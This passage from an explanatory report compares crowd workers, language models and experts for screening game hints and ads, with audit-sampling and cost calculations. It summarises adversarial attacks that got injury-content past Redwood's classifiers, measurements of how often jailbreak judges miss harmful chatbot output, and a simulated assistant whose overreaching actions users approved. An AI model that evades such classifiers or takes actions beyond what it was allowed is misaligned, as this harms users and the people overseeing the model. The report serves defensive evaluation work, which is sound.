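Google Research has studied the related question of whether a fixed budget is better spent on more items or on more raters for each item. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study, and *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, March 2026) summarises the results.

The study simulates using human ratings to compare two AI models. For each item, a simulator sets the share of people who would give each possible answer, then draws human ratings from that distribution. Model A's answers come from the same distribution, so it imitates people perfectly. Model B's come from a distribution mixed with 10% to 40% noise. Since model A is better by design, the researchers could check which combinations of items and raters detect the difference reliably.

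They fitted the simulator to real ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety (from the DICES conversations), offensive language and tweets about jobs. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 raters per item.

Korn and Welty conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. The best split between items and raters per item depends on what the researcher measures. Adding items generally helps more than adding raters if only the majority's answer matters, but more raters are necessary if the full range of opinion matters. About 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on every dataset for at least one way of measuring the difference.

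This first study treated the ratings of different items as independent, although the same person rates many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected this by resampling raters from the real data and keeping each rater's answers together. For the toxic comments, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Ignoring who gave which answer had made the evidence look stronger than it was. The significance tests in the Riddle Books experiments have the same fault.

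The follow-up also makes the advice about accuracy less certain. On the toxic comments, one rater per item worked best, in line with the first study. On DICES, 5,000 ratings was the smallest budget that was enough for accuracy, and 40 raters per conversation gave the clearest result.

The recommendation of more than ten raters does not directly apply to Riddle Books. The goal of the Google studies is to reproduce human opinion, including disagreements that reflect people's values, whereas a false hint is false even if most people approve it. Ertekin, Hirsh and Rudin (2012), in *Wisely Using a Budget for Crowdsourcing*, also estimate opinion, predicting a crowd's majority answer by asking only some of its members. This could save money on contested ads, where the requester may want the crowd's opinion. For hints, it would reproduce the crowd's mistakes at lower cost.

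The choice between more items and more answers per item carries over from benchmarks to screens, but a benchmark can leave out most possible items, while a screen blocks every pair that doesn't have enough answers. With the error rates from the first example, 54,000 answers would cover every pair in Riddle Books once and produce about 6,500 correct permissions and 17,400 wrong ones. If five workers must all agree, the same number of answers covers about 29,000 pairs and produces about 1,400 correct permissions and 200 wrong ones. The other 25,000 pairs stay blocked until someone pays for more answers.

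## Dividing the work among crowds, language models and experts

In Riddle Books, a mathematics game, experts write the hints and crowd workers judge where each one fits. Crowd workers can also write hints, and language models can also judge them. Google, which has far more to screen, has tried several ways of dividing the work for its ads.

### Who should write the hints

Before the screening experiments, researchers at the Center for Game Science paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents to rewrite a generic hint for the game so that it mentioned the story (Chen, Mandel and colleagues, 2016, *Crowdsourcing Accurate and Creative Word Problems and Hints*). A hint about adding things together might become "Which two groups of students are you adding together?"

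Workers saw the word problem, a pupil's wrong diagram, the correct next step and the generic hint. One version of the task had an ordinary tutorial. The other revealed the screen one part at a time, showing each part only after the worker had opened the explanation of the previous one. The first author rated 100 hints from each version without knowing which version each came from. An accurate hint had to fit the pupil's mistake, mention the story and not give away the answer.

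| | Hints written | Accurate | Accurate, without the most prolific workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tutorial | 2,138 | 50% | 42% |
| Step-by-step tutorial | 684 | 84% | 58% |

One person wrote almost 80% of the hints in the second version and got 92% of them right, so the 84% accuracy mostly reflects that person's work. Among the other workers, the step-by-step tutorial had a 16-point advantage. The published significance test for this difference uses a sample of 2,822, as if the researchers had rated every hint. With 100 rated hints in each group, p would be about .02 instead of below .0001. The two versions also ran in different months, so they may have attracted different workers.

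An accuracy of 58% is too low for hints that go straight to children. Chen and colleagues think it is important that other workers check and correct hints before a real system uses them. They would still rather let people write freely and check afterwards, because accuracy is easier to add later than creativity. In a related experiment, workers wrote word problems to match a diagram. Fill-in-the-blank templates guaranteed a match but produced the least creative problems. Only 44% of freely written problems matched the diagram, or 53% when workers also had to mark which phrase belonged to which part of it.

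Crowd workers write hints cheaply, so checking the hints becomes the bottleneck. Each hint costs five cents and 58% are accurate, so an accurate hint costs about nine cents. But if the system may show a hint in any of 540 states, judging where that one hint fits takes four and a half hours. All 2,822 crowd-written hints would create 1.5 million hint-state pairs to judge, and language models, which can write hints even faster, would add more. Having experts write about 100 good hints therefore also keeps the judging manageable.

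One hint the researchers rejected was "12 elk + 8 wolves = 20 animals". The sum is correct and may well fit the diagram, but it solves the exercise for the pupil. A crowd worker asked only whether the hint "applies" could easily approve it. It therefore makes sense for an expert to check each hint on its own first, which takes less than an hour for 100 hints, and for the crowd to judge only where the hints that pass fit.

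### Experts for the ads that models cannot decide

By 2011, Google was already dividing ad review between models and experts. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes how it blocked ads that, for example, sold counterfeit goods, made false medical claims or led to phishing sites. Many models scored each ad. If they were confident enough, the system blocked or allowed the ad automatically. Otherwise, the ad could go to a trained expert.

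Google had also tried crowd workers in pilot experiments but found their labels not good enough. Sculley and colleagues give no figures, but the result is plausible because fraudulent advertisers try to look honest, and non-experts often can't tell the difference. The pilots are weak evidence about tasks like checking hints in Riddle Books, where nobody designs a wrong hint to fool the checker.

Google used something close to a crowd to find out how ordinary users perceived ads, since its experts might see them differently. The results of these large evaluations consistently matched the experts' opinion. The same people can therefore be useful for judging whether an ad bothers users but not whether its seller is a fraud.

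To use the experts' time well, Google sorted ads by language, by age and status, and by the models' estimates of how likely they were to be harmful. Experts reviewed some ads from every group. Within a group, ads with more views were more likely to be chosen. The program divided each ad's number of views by a random number between 0 and 1 and chose the ads with the highest results. If the cut-off is 100,000, for example, the program always chooses an ad with a million views, while one with 1,000 views has a 1% chance. If the smaller ad is chosen, it counts as 100,000 views in estimates of the total, because it represents similar ads that were not chosen. This method raised the effective impact of the experts' work by 50%, compared with drawing a separate sample for each purpose.

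A game's designers could choose pairs for its experts in the same way, because a bad hint for a diagram that thousands of pupils draw on the first level does more damage than one for a rare diagram on the last level.

Experts could also write their own rules for blocking ads. These rules accounted for less than 4% of the system's impact, but they could take effect within minutes of the discovery of a new kind of fraud, before there was enough data to train a model.

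### One review for many similar ads

Language models can judge many ads that once needed a person, but running one on every ad is expensive. Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, describe how Google reduced the number of reviews. They tested the method on image ads, under a policy that restricts nudity and other sexual content. It has five steps:

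1. Software picks out suspicious images. These resemble known violations, come from accounts that have broken the rules, or get a high score from an older, cheaper model.
2. It removes duplicates, inactive ads and images that already have a label, then chooses a varied sample of the rest to represent the others.
3. A language model that can read images answers a question about each one, such as whether it contains sexually suggestive content.
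4. The software copies each answer to images that are nearly the same, including new ones as they arrive.
5. The labelled images go back into step 1, where they help to find more suspicious ones.

Policy experts tried several wordings of the question on a small set of labelled images and chose the best. Google then tuned the model further on labelled examples. It has to do this only once per policy, so a little expert time affects a very large number of decisions.

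In a run on 400 million images from 30 days, the first two steps left about 400,000, or 0.1%, for the language model. Copying its answers doubled the number of ads labelled as violations. The whole system found roughly twice as many violations as an older model, with higher precision, and helped remove more than 15% of the views of image ads that broke this policy.

Qiao and colleagues do not report what share of all violations the system found. If the older model found 20%, for example, the new system found about 40% and still missed most of them. An image that does not look suspicious in step 1 never reaches the language model, so it stays online unless another system catches it. In Riddle Books, by contrast, a pair that nobody judges stays blocked, so a similar selection step would only make the system lose some harmless hints.

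Most of the saving comes from the selection, not the language model. At half a minute per image, people would need about 3.3 million hours to look at 400 million images, but only about 3,300 hours to look at the 400,000 that remain after selection, which a crowd could do.

Copying an answer also copies any mistake in it. That risk is reasonable for nudity, because nearly identical pictures usually show the same amount of it. Copying would be a bad idea for Riddle Books, where two diagrams may differ only in the one block that determines whether the hint is right. It would also fail for the stroller ads that hurt Gillian Brockell, because the harm depended on her situation and the picture was the same for everyone.

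More recent work at Google aims to react faster to new kinds of violation. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks up labelled examples similar to a new ad and gives them to the language model along with the ad. Google can then act on a new pattern within days. This method resembles the use of precedents for contested decisions and has the same weakness, since a wrong label in the collection can affect every similar ad.

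Google says it still uses people alongside machine learning. The machine learning detects violations, engineers improve the products, and analysts and experts identify new trends. Google's *Ads Safety Report* for 2025 claims that the company blocked over 99% of violating ads before anyone saw them. That figure can only include violations that Google eventually found, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

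### Ads that offend only in context

Some ads are acceptable on their own but offensive next to a particular search. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing User Safety*, give the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for dresses for an eight-year-old's graduation. Their system at Google judges about 100 billion search-ad pairs a day, which are effectively state-action pairs.

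Trial and error would be dangerous here for the same reason as in Brockell's case. People may click on an ad because it shocks them, and a system that treats clicks as a sign of interest will then show it to more people.

The system starts with human judgements of whether showing a particular ad for a particular search would be inappropriate or harmful. Raters saw the search and the ad's picture and title, and had detailed guidelines with examples. Some search-ad pairs came from ads that users had seen, and others from ads that existing filters had rejected, because the ads users had seen would have included too few offensive ones.

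Google then cleaned the labels. It used the majority answer when raters disagreed. It regularly tested raters on clear-cut examples and kept labels only from those who did well. A specialist team also reviewed labels that looked wrong, such as "offensive" labels on pairs that an early model had rated acceptable with high confidence. Kumar and colleagues do not specify whether the raters were crowd workers or trained staff, or how often they agreed.

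Offensive pairs were still very rare, and raters struggled to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they saw was harmless. A program therefore searched for ads whose pictures and landing pages resembled those of known offensive ads, and raters judged several thousand of the borderline pairs it found. A large version of Google's Gemini model learned from the human labels and labelled an enormous number of more pairs. A much smaller and faster model learned only from Gemini's labels. It now checks ads just before the auction that decides which ones appear, and it blocks about one in 10,000.

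People judged only a tiny fraction of the pairs, but their mistakes can pass from the large model to the small one and from there to billions of decisions. The quality of human labels had already limited Google's earlier system, which learned directly from them, and more complex models often just became more confident in their wrong answers.

In a live test, Google showed more than 80% fewer offensive pairs with the new filter than with the earlier system, with the same rate of false alarms. A second, larger Gemini model counted the offensive pairs. Google had compared this model with its own experts on difficult examples. When the model and an expert disagreed, a panel of policy experts sided with the model more often than with the expert.

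That comparison cannot reveal mistakes that the model and the expert both made. Kumar and colleagues gave the judging model a different structure from the model that trained the filter, so that the two would be less likely to miss the same things, but both models are derived from Gemini. Suppose the judge counts 1,000 offensive pairs with the old filter and 200 with the new one, a reduction of 80%. If both filters also let through 300 pairs that no Gemini model recognises as offensive, the true figures are 1,300 and 500, and the reduction is only 62%. People could check a random sample of the pairs that the judge labelled harmless to see whether this is a problem.

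### Choosing examples for experts to label

The ad system needed thousands of human labels, but a few hundred may be enough if an expert provides them and a program chooses the examples well. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025), a summary of a Google Research post, describes an experiment that replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert labels. The experts worked in five or six rounds and concentrated on examples near the model's decision boundary, which are the hardest for the model to classify.

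A model with 3.25 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, then agreed with experts 55% to 65% better than after training on the crowd labels. This is a relative improvement, so it doesn't show the final level of agreement. The reduction in the title is the largest that Google reports for its production systems. Going from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450 reduces the number by a factor of roughly 220 to 400.

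The experiment changed both the people and the selection of examples, so the improvement may come from either. Crowd workers might have done nearly as well with the same few hundred examples, or worse, since the cases that confuse a model often confuse people too.

For Riddle Books, a program could look for pairs of nearly identical diagrams where a model gives opposite answers about the same hint. An expert who judges both diagrams would show the model which difference matters. 450 such judgements would take less than four hours at half a minute each.

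Labelling only the cases where a model's confidence is lowest is a good way to train it, but a poor way to check it for errors. For example, a model may classify a hint to add a block as correct with high confidence because it fails to detect that the block is already there. An expert who sees only low-confidence cases will never see this error.

### How much harm language models miss

If a language model replaces people in judging pairs, its most important error is passing a harmful pair. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four automated judges on 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests. Three people had labelled each response, and the majority label determined whether it counted as harmful. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, a model trained to recognise harmful responses. The other three were small general-purpose models given a short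 instruction.

Gao's figures imply that 270 of the responses were harmful and 326 harmless, from which one can calculate the precision of each judge's permissions:

| | Harmful responses it caught | Precision of flags | Precision of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 98% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 56% |
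| Passing everything | 0% | – | 55% |

Qwen2.5-7B is hardly better as a screen than approving everything, and Qwen2.5-3B is even worse. Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four by the usual measure, because 94% of its flags were right, but it raised only about 50 flags and missed 223 harmful responses.

All three general models are small and date from 2024, so these results don't show what today's best models can do. Gao also did not try to improve the instruction, and its wording may explain some of the misses. The classifier had an advantage because the responses came from the validation set of its own benchmark. Gemini 3.5 caught most of the unsafe Bluesky posts when it was given a detailed policy. Dedicated classifiers can also do badly, as two of the guard models in *Safety-Flag* did. A requester therefore has to test a judge on the material it will screen rather than choose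 it by type.

Larger models have also reproduced the crowd's answers reasonably well. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) had six models label nearly 100,000 posts about the 2024 US election, using five categories, including hate speech and conspiracy. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller model from each of the same three families. For comparison, 34 Mechanical Turk workers labelled 1,000 of the posts, with three workers per post.

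The models in the best combinations agreed with each other somewhat more than the workers in the best sets did (0.70 against 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement). Measured against the workers' labels, the models found 68% of the posts in the satire category, the lowest share for any category, and 90% in speculation, the highest. A screen that blocked every post the models placed in these categories would therefore still pass 10% to 32% of the posts the workers had marked.

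Higher agreement among models doesn't mean they were right more often, because they may share mistakes. Wang and colleagues collected the human labels in September 2025, soon after Xu and Malkin had suspected most of their Mechanical Turk participants of using language models. Some of the people labelling for Wang and colleagues may have used them too, so part of the agreement between people and models could be agreement between models.

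### Biases that agreement scores hide

In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue and Vance (2026) compared seven language models with crowd raters on comments from news sites and found an error that no overall score would have revealed. Two of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, are recent. The other five, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3, OLMo 2, Granite 3.1 and Llama 3.1, were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

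All seven tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Haiku judged 1.25 million comments. Of those that the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of the ones without a "you" and 51% of the ones with four or more, while a single crowd rater flagged 6% and 10% respectively. When a friendly comment recommended that "you" read an article, Haiku called it toxic, but it did not when the same sentence said "they".

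Haiku flagged 22% of all comments, compared with 7.6% for the crowd. Even if it caught every comment that the crowd called toxic, about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong by the crowd's standard.

In a screen, such false alarms don't let harmful actions through, but they do block harmless ones, and they may block one kind much more than others. Hints often address the pupil as "you", so a model with this bias could reject the most direct and personal ones. Yue and Vance did not test hints, and Haiku did not show the bias in conversations between people and chatbots, so the bias may not matter here. An easy check is to rewrite a few dozen hints without "you" and see whether the model's answers change.

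Replies deep in a discussion use the word "you" more often, so Haiku's labels wrongly showed discussions becoming more toxic as they went on. Showing Haiku the comment each reply was answering made this false trend stronger. Closer agreement with the crowd did not ensure a correct trend either. When the models each flagged as many comments as the crowd did, Haiku agreed with the crowd slightly better than Gemma did (0.31 against 0.26), but its labels still showed toxicity rising, whereas Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling.

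Yue and Vance propose having people label a sample of the comments and using their answers to correct the model's. The model's scores help to choose comments that matter most to the result and are hard to predict. Because each comment's chance of selection is known, the program can correct for the uneven sample. In their simulations, 1,000 human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's false trend. The method corrects totals and trends, not the verdict on each comment, so a requester could use it to estimate how many of a model's permissions are wrong but not to find which ones.

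Agreement with people also means little if the people are often wrong. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers usually accept a model as a judge because its scores correlate with human scores, without checking whether the human scores were any good. They also cite evidence that models often apply a criterion differently from how the instructions define it. Studies that use the same human ratings may give models different tasks. For a well-known collection of summaries, people had compared five summaries at once on a scale from 1 to 5, but later studies had models rate one at a time or compare two, on scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100.

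A model judge for hints needs expert labels as its standard, even if it is meant to replace the crowd. In Riddle Books, an extreme case, a model that perfectly imitated the workers in the plainest version of the task would have a precision of 27%.

### Routing each pair

A requester could divide a job like Riddle Books among crowd workers, language models and experts as follows. Some evidence supports each step, but the procedure as a whole is untested.

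1. Take out the contested pairs. If people would still disagree after understanding all the facts, the question belongs with those whom the action may affect. Pairs that include private posts should not go to strangers either, unless the users have agreed.
2. Have an expert check each action by itself and remove any that would be harmful in every state, such as a hint that gives the answer.
3. Have an expert label a few hundred random pairs. Use them to estimate the base rate and to choose a model, a wording and a threshold by the precision of the resulting permissions. If no model clearly beats the base rate, skip the next step.
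4. Let the model judge all the pairs, and keep those that it rejects blocked.
5. Give the pairs that it passes to crowd workers, who must explain each "yes" and do not see the model's answer. Permit a pair only if every worker who judges it says "yes".
6. Have an expert confirm the approved pairs, starting with those that most people will see. The expert's corrections can serve as test questions for workers and as examples for the model.

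Workers should not see the model's answer in step 5, because people tend to adopt such suggestions and the requester would then pay twice for the same opinion.

The potential benefit is large. Take the same invented error rates as before, with 15% of the 54,000 pairs harmless and workers who say "yes" to 80% of the harmless pairs and 38% of the harmful ones. Three workers must agree, and the requester stops asking after the first "no". Suppose a model passes 80% of the harmless pairs and 10% of the harmful ones:

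| | Crowd alone | Model first, then crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that workers judge | 54,000 | 11,070 |
| Answers from workers | about 89,700 | about 22,800 |
| Correct permissions | about 4,150 | about 3,320 |
| Wrong permissions | about 2,520 | about 250 |
| Precision | 62% | 93% |

The model cuts the crowd's work by three-quarters, from about 750 hours to 190 at half a minute per answer. It also removes nine-tenths of the wrong permissions, but loses a fifth of the correct ones.

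This assumes that the model and the workers make unrelated mistakes. In the worst case, the harmful pairs that get past the model look as good to workers as the harmless ones. The workers would then grant about 2,350 wrong permissions, nearly as many as with the crowd alone, and precision would be 59%, the same as with the model alone. The real result is probably between these two cases, since a sensible-sounding hint about the flying cats can mislead a model as well as a person. The expert's checks in step 6 would soon show which case is closer, because a sample of 100 is enough to tell 93% from 59%.

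The procedure also needs a list of states, which isn't available for an AI agent that answers emails or makes purchases on someone's behalf. Asking the user to approve every unforeseen action is a weak safeguard. In Yan's simulation of such an assistant, people approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead. A company could screen the most common combinations of state and action beforehand and have a trained reviewer check any other action that is hard to undo, such as a payment, before the agent takes it.

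## Auditing the result and comparing what each design costs

Every way of dividing the work produces a list of permissions, and someone has to find out how many are wrong before the system uses them. Checking every permission is safest. If the list is too long for that, the requester can estimate the number of errors from a random sample.

### Who should do the checking

In the Riddle Books experiments, Mandel and colleagues relied on one judge, the first author. The software hid which design each answer came from, so he could not favour the designs he had hoped would win. But hiding the design does not show whether he was too strict or too lenient overall, and one borderline answer decided whether the first fake-gold result was significant. He judged about 425 answers in the four experiments. At half a minute each, a second judge would have needed only about three and a half hours.

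Judges also miss errors. Suppose an audit finds no wrong permissions, which would put the error rate below 1% if the judge were perfect. If the judge notices only 80% of wrong permissions, the upper limit rises to 1.25%. With two such judges working independently, it is 1.04% if the requester counts a permission as wrong whenever either judge objects. This policy suits a screen, which puts precision first. For comparing designs, having a third person settle disagreements is fairer.

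### How many permissions to check

If 1% of permissions are wrong, the chance that 300 independent checks find no errors is 0.99^300, or 4.9%. An audit that finds none in 300 therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If it does find errors, the limit rises:

| Wrong permissions found in 300 | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
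| 10 | 5.6% |

Each check covers a larger share of a small batch, so fewer checks are needed. For the 1,246 permissions from the rules in Experiment 4, about 255 checks that found no errors would be enough to show that at most 1% were wrong.

*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) advises having experts inspect at least 500 items in most cases. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) found only a few works that reported an error rate, and all of them gave a single figure without a margin of error. The Riddle Books papers also omit the margin of error. In Experiment 4, case-by-case judgements had a precision of 24%, based on 98 checks, which gives a 95% interval of about 17% to 33%. The rules had a precision of 41%, based on 102 checks, with an interval of about 32% to 51%.

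A requester who only wants to know whether a batch is good enough can use acceptance sampling. The requester chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable one, and how often the test may reject a good batch or accept a bad one. For example, to accept a batch with 1% errors at least 95% of the time and one with 5% errors at most 5% of the time, the requester checks 181 permissions and accepts the batch if no more than four are wrong. Klie and colleagues show that acceptance sampling can need up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with the same guarantees.

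The judge can also stop at the fifth error, because the batch has then failed. With the rules from Experiment 4, where 59% of permissions were wrong, the fifth error would come after eight or nine checks on average. Comparing the two designs took 200 judgements, but about 15, taking seven to eight minutes, would have been enough to show that neither was ready for children.

### Sampling across workers and rules

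These calculations assume that errors are independent, so Klie and colleagues recommend sampling whole units. If people have marked names in a text, for example, an auditor should draw sentences rather than single names, because names in the same sentence often depend on each other. The natural unit is the rule when auditing rules, and the worker when auditing single judgements.

If 300 permissions come equally from seven workers, and the correctness of any two permissions from the same worker has a correlation of 0.1, the sample is worth only about 58 independent checks. Finding no errors then puts the error rate below about 5%, instead of the 1% that 300 independent checks would give.

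A good audit therefore samples permissions from every worker and every rule, then weights the results. Suppose one rule permits a hint in 500 states and ten others permit hints in 50 states each. An expert checks five permissions from each rule and finds one out of five correct for the broad rule and 40 out of 50 correct for the others. The unweighted precision is 41 out of 55, or 75%. But the broad rule supplies half of all permissions and was right in 20% of those checked, so the weighted estimate is 50%. The expert can also see from the audit which rule to repair first.

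Permissions that workers disagreed on or a language model flagged are a good place to look for errors to fix, but estimating how common errors are requires a random sample.

### Severity and change

A single error rate counts a clumsy hint the same as a false one, so it is better to record the two separately and set a stricter limit for false hints. If 300 checks find six clumsy hints and no false ones, the overall error rate is below about 4%, but the rate of false hints is below 1%.

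Some errors are too harmful to check only by random sample. If a social network has permitted ads for baby products to people who recently posted about a bereavement, a person should check every such permission. For milder harms, a requester can weight each error by multiplying its severity score by the number of people likely to see it. A false hint with a score of 10 that 1,000 pupils see would count twice as much as a clumsy hint with a score of 1 that 5,000 pupils see.

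A passed audit applies only to the actions, states and users it covered. New hints and levels in Riddle Books create pairs that no worker has judged. An existing hint can also become harmful if younger pupils start playing the game.

The system can also make an audit out of date by changing how often it uses each permission. Suppose ten of 1,000 permissions are wrong, but they lead to quick clicks, so the system uses them ten times as often as the others. Wrong permissions then account for about 9% of what users see, although the list still has an error rate of 1%. After launch, the requester should therefore sample from the actions that users saw. A monthly check of 59 of these actions takes half an hour, and finding no errors suggests that the rate is below 5%.

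### An early attempt at very low failure rates

An error rate of 1% is still far too high if one mistake could be a catastrophe. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to achieve a much lower rate on a harmless stand-in for such a problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). It had a language model add one sentence to three sentences of fan fiction, and trained a second model, a classifier, to reject any addition in which a character was injured. In the terms used for Riddle Books, the three original sentences are the state and the new sentence is the action.

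More than 100 paid contractors labelled the examples, but 25 of them produced over 95% of the labels. Their written definition counted illness, death and any injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. To show that they understood the task, they first had to match the staff's answers on ten examples. Staff then audited some of their later work.

Labellers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the classifier learned to treat "unsure" as an injury. Most training examples (89%) got only one label. When people disagreed, a staff member's label took priority. If there was none, the most common answer was used, and ties went to the more cautious answer. For the final test, which had stricter checks, two people labelled each of 100,033 new examples, and a more trusted person settled the 391 disagreements.

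Ziegler and colleagues compared four classifiers on a test set containing 2,447 injuries. Three of the classifiers had also trained on examples designed to fool them. Each of the four missed two or three injuries. When a classifier rejects a sentence, the story generator tries again, up to 100 times. After adjusting for these retries, the researchers estimated that 2.2 to 4.9 of every 100,000 accepted sentences contained an injury, depending on the classifier. The 95% intervals start at zero, with upper limits between 5.6 and 10 per 100,000, and the researchers warn that the real uncertainty is probably larger.

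The classifiers achieved this by being very cautious, rejecting about a quarter of harmless sentences. The final one let through about 73,700 harmless sentences and two injuries, a precision of 99.997%. Injuries were so rare that approving everything would have given 97.6%. It is fairer to compare this classifier with Riddle Books by how much more likely each screen was to permit something harmless than something harmful. The classifier was about 900 times as likely to permit a harmless sentence as an injury. If 15% of pairs were harmless, workers in the plainest Riddle Books task were about twice as likely to permit a harmless hint as a harmful one.

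Labeling mistakes limit how much these low rates can be trusted. If all 391 disagreements arose because one person missed an injury, and people miss injuries independently, each person missed about 9% of them. Both people would then have missed the same 19 or so injuries, which would be labeled harmless in the test set. If a classifier let some of those through, its score would not count them as misses. Because of a miscommunication, people labeling the test set also had no "unsure" option, so they had to call borderline cases an injury or not. Together, the four classifiers missed only four different examples, and the researchers considered just one of these clearly an injury.

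Failures were rare on ordinary stories but not hard to find on purpose. Contractors using a tool that suggested replacement words took an average of 13 minutes to write an injury that got past the first classifier, and 26 minutes for the final one, which had been trained on earlier attacks. Most of these examples were indirect or ambiguous, but after about an hour, one researcher got a sentence accepted in which a character's heart explodes. Screens for ads need this kind of test as well as a random sample, because dishonest advertisers will look for ways past them.

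Random sampling also takes a great deal of work at such low error rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one permission in 100,000 is wrong, people would have to check about 300,000 permissions without finding an error. At half a minute each, that would take one judge 2,500 hours.

### What a correct permission costs

Mandel and colleagues published what they paid and how many permissions they received, but not the cost per correct permission. The costs below are calculated from their figures. They include pay for work that the filters later discarded, but exclude platform fees.

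Workers earned $0.93 per case-by-case HIT and $3.62 per rule-writing HIT, for a total of about $109 per design in Experiment 4. Case-by-case judgements produced about 65 correct permissions, at $1.69 each, and rules produced about 511, at $0.21 each. But rules also produced about 735 wrong permissions, compared with 204 from case-by-case judgements.

The cost of one-sided explanation, where workers gave a reason only for a "yes", is less certain because the papers do not report how many HITs each group completed. If the two groups in Experiment 3 each completed half of the 152 HITs, the eight correct permissions from one-sided explanation cost $70.68, or about $8.84 each. If the one-sided group instead completed 40% or 60% of the HITs, each correct permission cost about $7 or $11, respectively. Two-sided explanation, where workers also explained a "no", cost about $4.25 per correct permission,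 assuming an even split.

This makes one-sided explanation look five times as expensive as fake gold alone, which cost $1.69 per correct permission in Experiment 4. But one-sided explanation was cheaper in Experiment 2, where the two designs ran side by side. With an even split of HITs, a correct permission cost $4.70 with one-sided explanation and $8.74 with fake gold alone. Fake gold produced more than six times as many permissions per HIT in Experiment 4 as in Experiment 2, so differences between workers can outweigh differences between designs. A requester should only compare costs within one experiment.

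The rules also cost more than the workers' pay because, as Mandel and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to design the predicates, the basic conditions in the menus, for each new field. If that took 20 hours at $50 an hour, the rules would have to produce about 680 correct permissions before they became cheaper than the single judgements in Experiment 4. They produced 511, but a system that keeps gaining actions can reuse the same predicates.

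Wrong permissions do harm if nobody removes them. The rules in Experiment 4 gave about 1.4 wrong permissions for every correct one, so using them unchecked makes sense only if a correct permission does at least 1.4 times as much good as a wrong one does harm. The ratio is 3.2 for single judgements and about 0.24 for one-sided explanation in Experiments 2 and 3 combined. One-sided explanation is therefore the only one of the three designs that could be worth using unchecked when a wrong hint does more harm than a correct one does good.

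### Adding an expert

Mandel and colleagues suggest having an expert confirm the crowd's permissions. The expert would make an average of 1/precision checks for each permission confirmed, which is 4.2 checks at a precision of 24%, 2.4 at 41% and 1.15 at 87%.

Let k be the crowd's pay per permission, correct or not, e the expert's price per check, and p the precision. Then

cost per confirmed permission = (k + e) / p

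Without a crowd, the expert checks pairs at random. If b is the base rate, the share of all pairs that are harmless, each confirmed permission costs e/b. The crowd saves money if

e > k × b / (p − b)

and only if its precision is higher than the base rate. The table assumes that 15% of pairs are harmless and that an expert makes 120 checks an hour. The last column uses an expert who earns $60 an hour, or $0.50 per check.

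| | Crowd pay per permission | Precision | Crowd saves money if an expert costs more than | Cost per confirmed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake gold, Experiment 4 | $0.40 | 24% | $0.67 per check ($81 an hour) | $3.77 |
| Rules, Experiment 4 | $0.09 | 41% | $0.05 per check ($6 an hour) | $1.43 |
| One-sided explanation, Experiments 2 and 3 | $5.07 | 81% | $1.16 per check ($139 an hour) | $6.90 |
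| Expert alone | – | – | – | $3.33 |

With these figures, only the rules are cheaper than giving every pair to the $60-an-hour expert. This result depends heavily on the share of pairs that are harmless, which is unknown. If only 5% were harmless, the expert alone would cost $10 per confirmed permission, and all three crowd designs would be cheaper. If 24% or more were harmless, the single judgements from Experiment 4 could not save money, whatever the expert charged.

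Money may also matter less than the expert's time, since few people know how pupils behave in this game. An expert working alone would need 56 hours to confirm 1,000 permissions, compared with 35 after crowd screening with fake gold, 20 with rules and 10 with one-sided explanation. One-sided explanation therefore saves the expert ten hours over rules, but at the pay and precision in the table, it is cheaper overall only if an expert costs more than about $600 an hour.

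An expert using the rule interface is a stronger alternative to the crowd. At the crowd's speed, an expert could write rules for all 100 hints in seven to nine hours. Just confirming the crowd's 1,246 permissions, which came from at most 77 rules, would take more than ten. Nobody has tested how precise an expert's rules would be, and the eight predicates would limit them too. But having an expert write the rules may be the cheapest approach for a job as small as Riddle Books. A crowd makes more sense for a social network, which has far too many ads for experts to write every rule.

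A sample audit also has a fixed cost. Having two people check 300 permissions takes five hours in total, or $300 at $60 an hour, almost three times what the crowd earned for the rules. Confirming all 1,246 permissions once would cost $623 and remove the errors as well as count them, so for a list this short it makes sense to confirm everything and have a second expert check a sample of the confirmed permissions. Auditing 300 permissions would add almost nothing to the total cost for a list of a million.

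### The designs compared

The number in brackets after each precision is how many permissions the judge checked. Costs from Experiments 1 to 3 are calculated on the assumption that each group completed an equal share of the HITs.

| Design | Precision | Correct permissions per $100 | Time to finish | Pay per correct permission | Expert checks per confirmed permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, Experiment 1 | 27% (37) | 39 | Not published | $2.58 | 3.7 |
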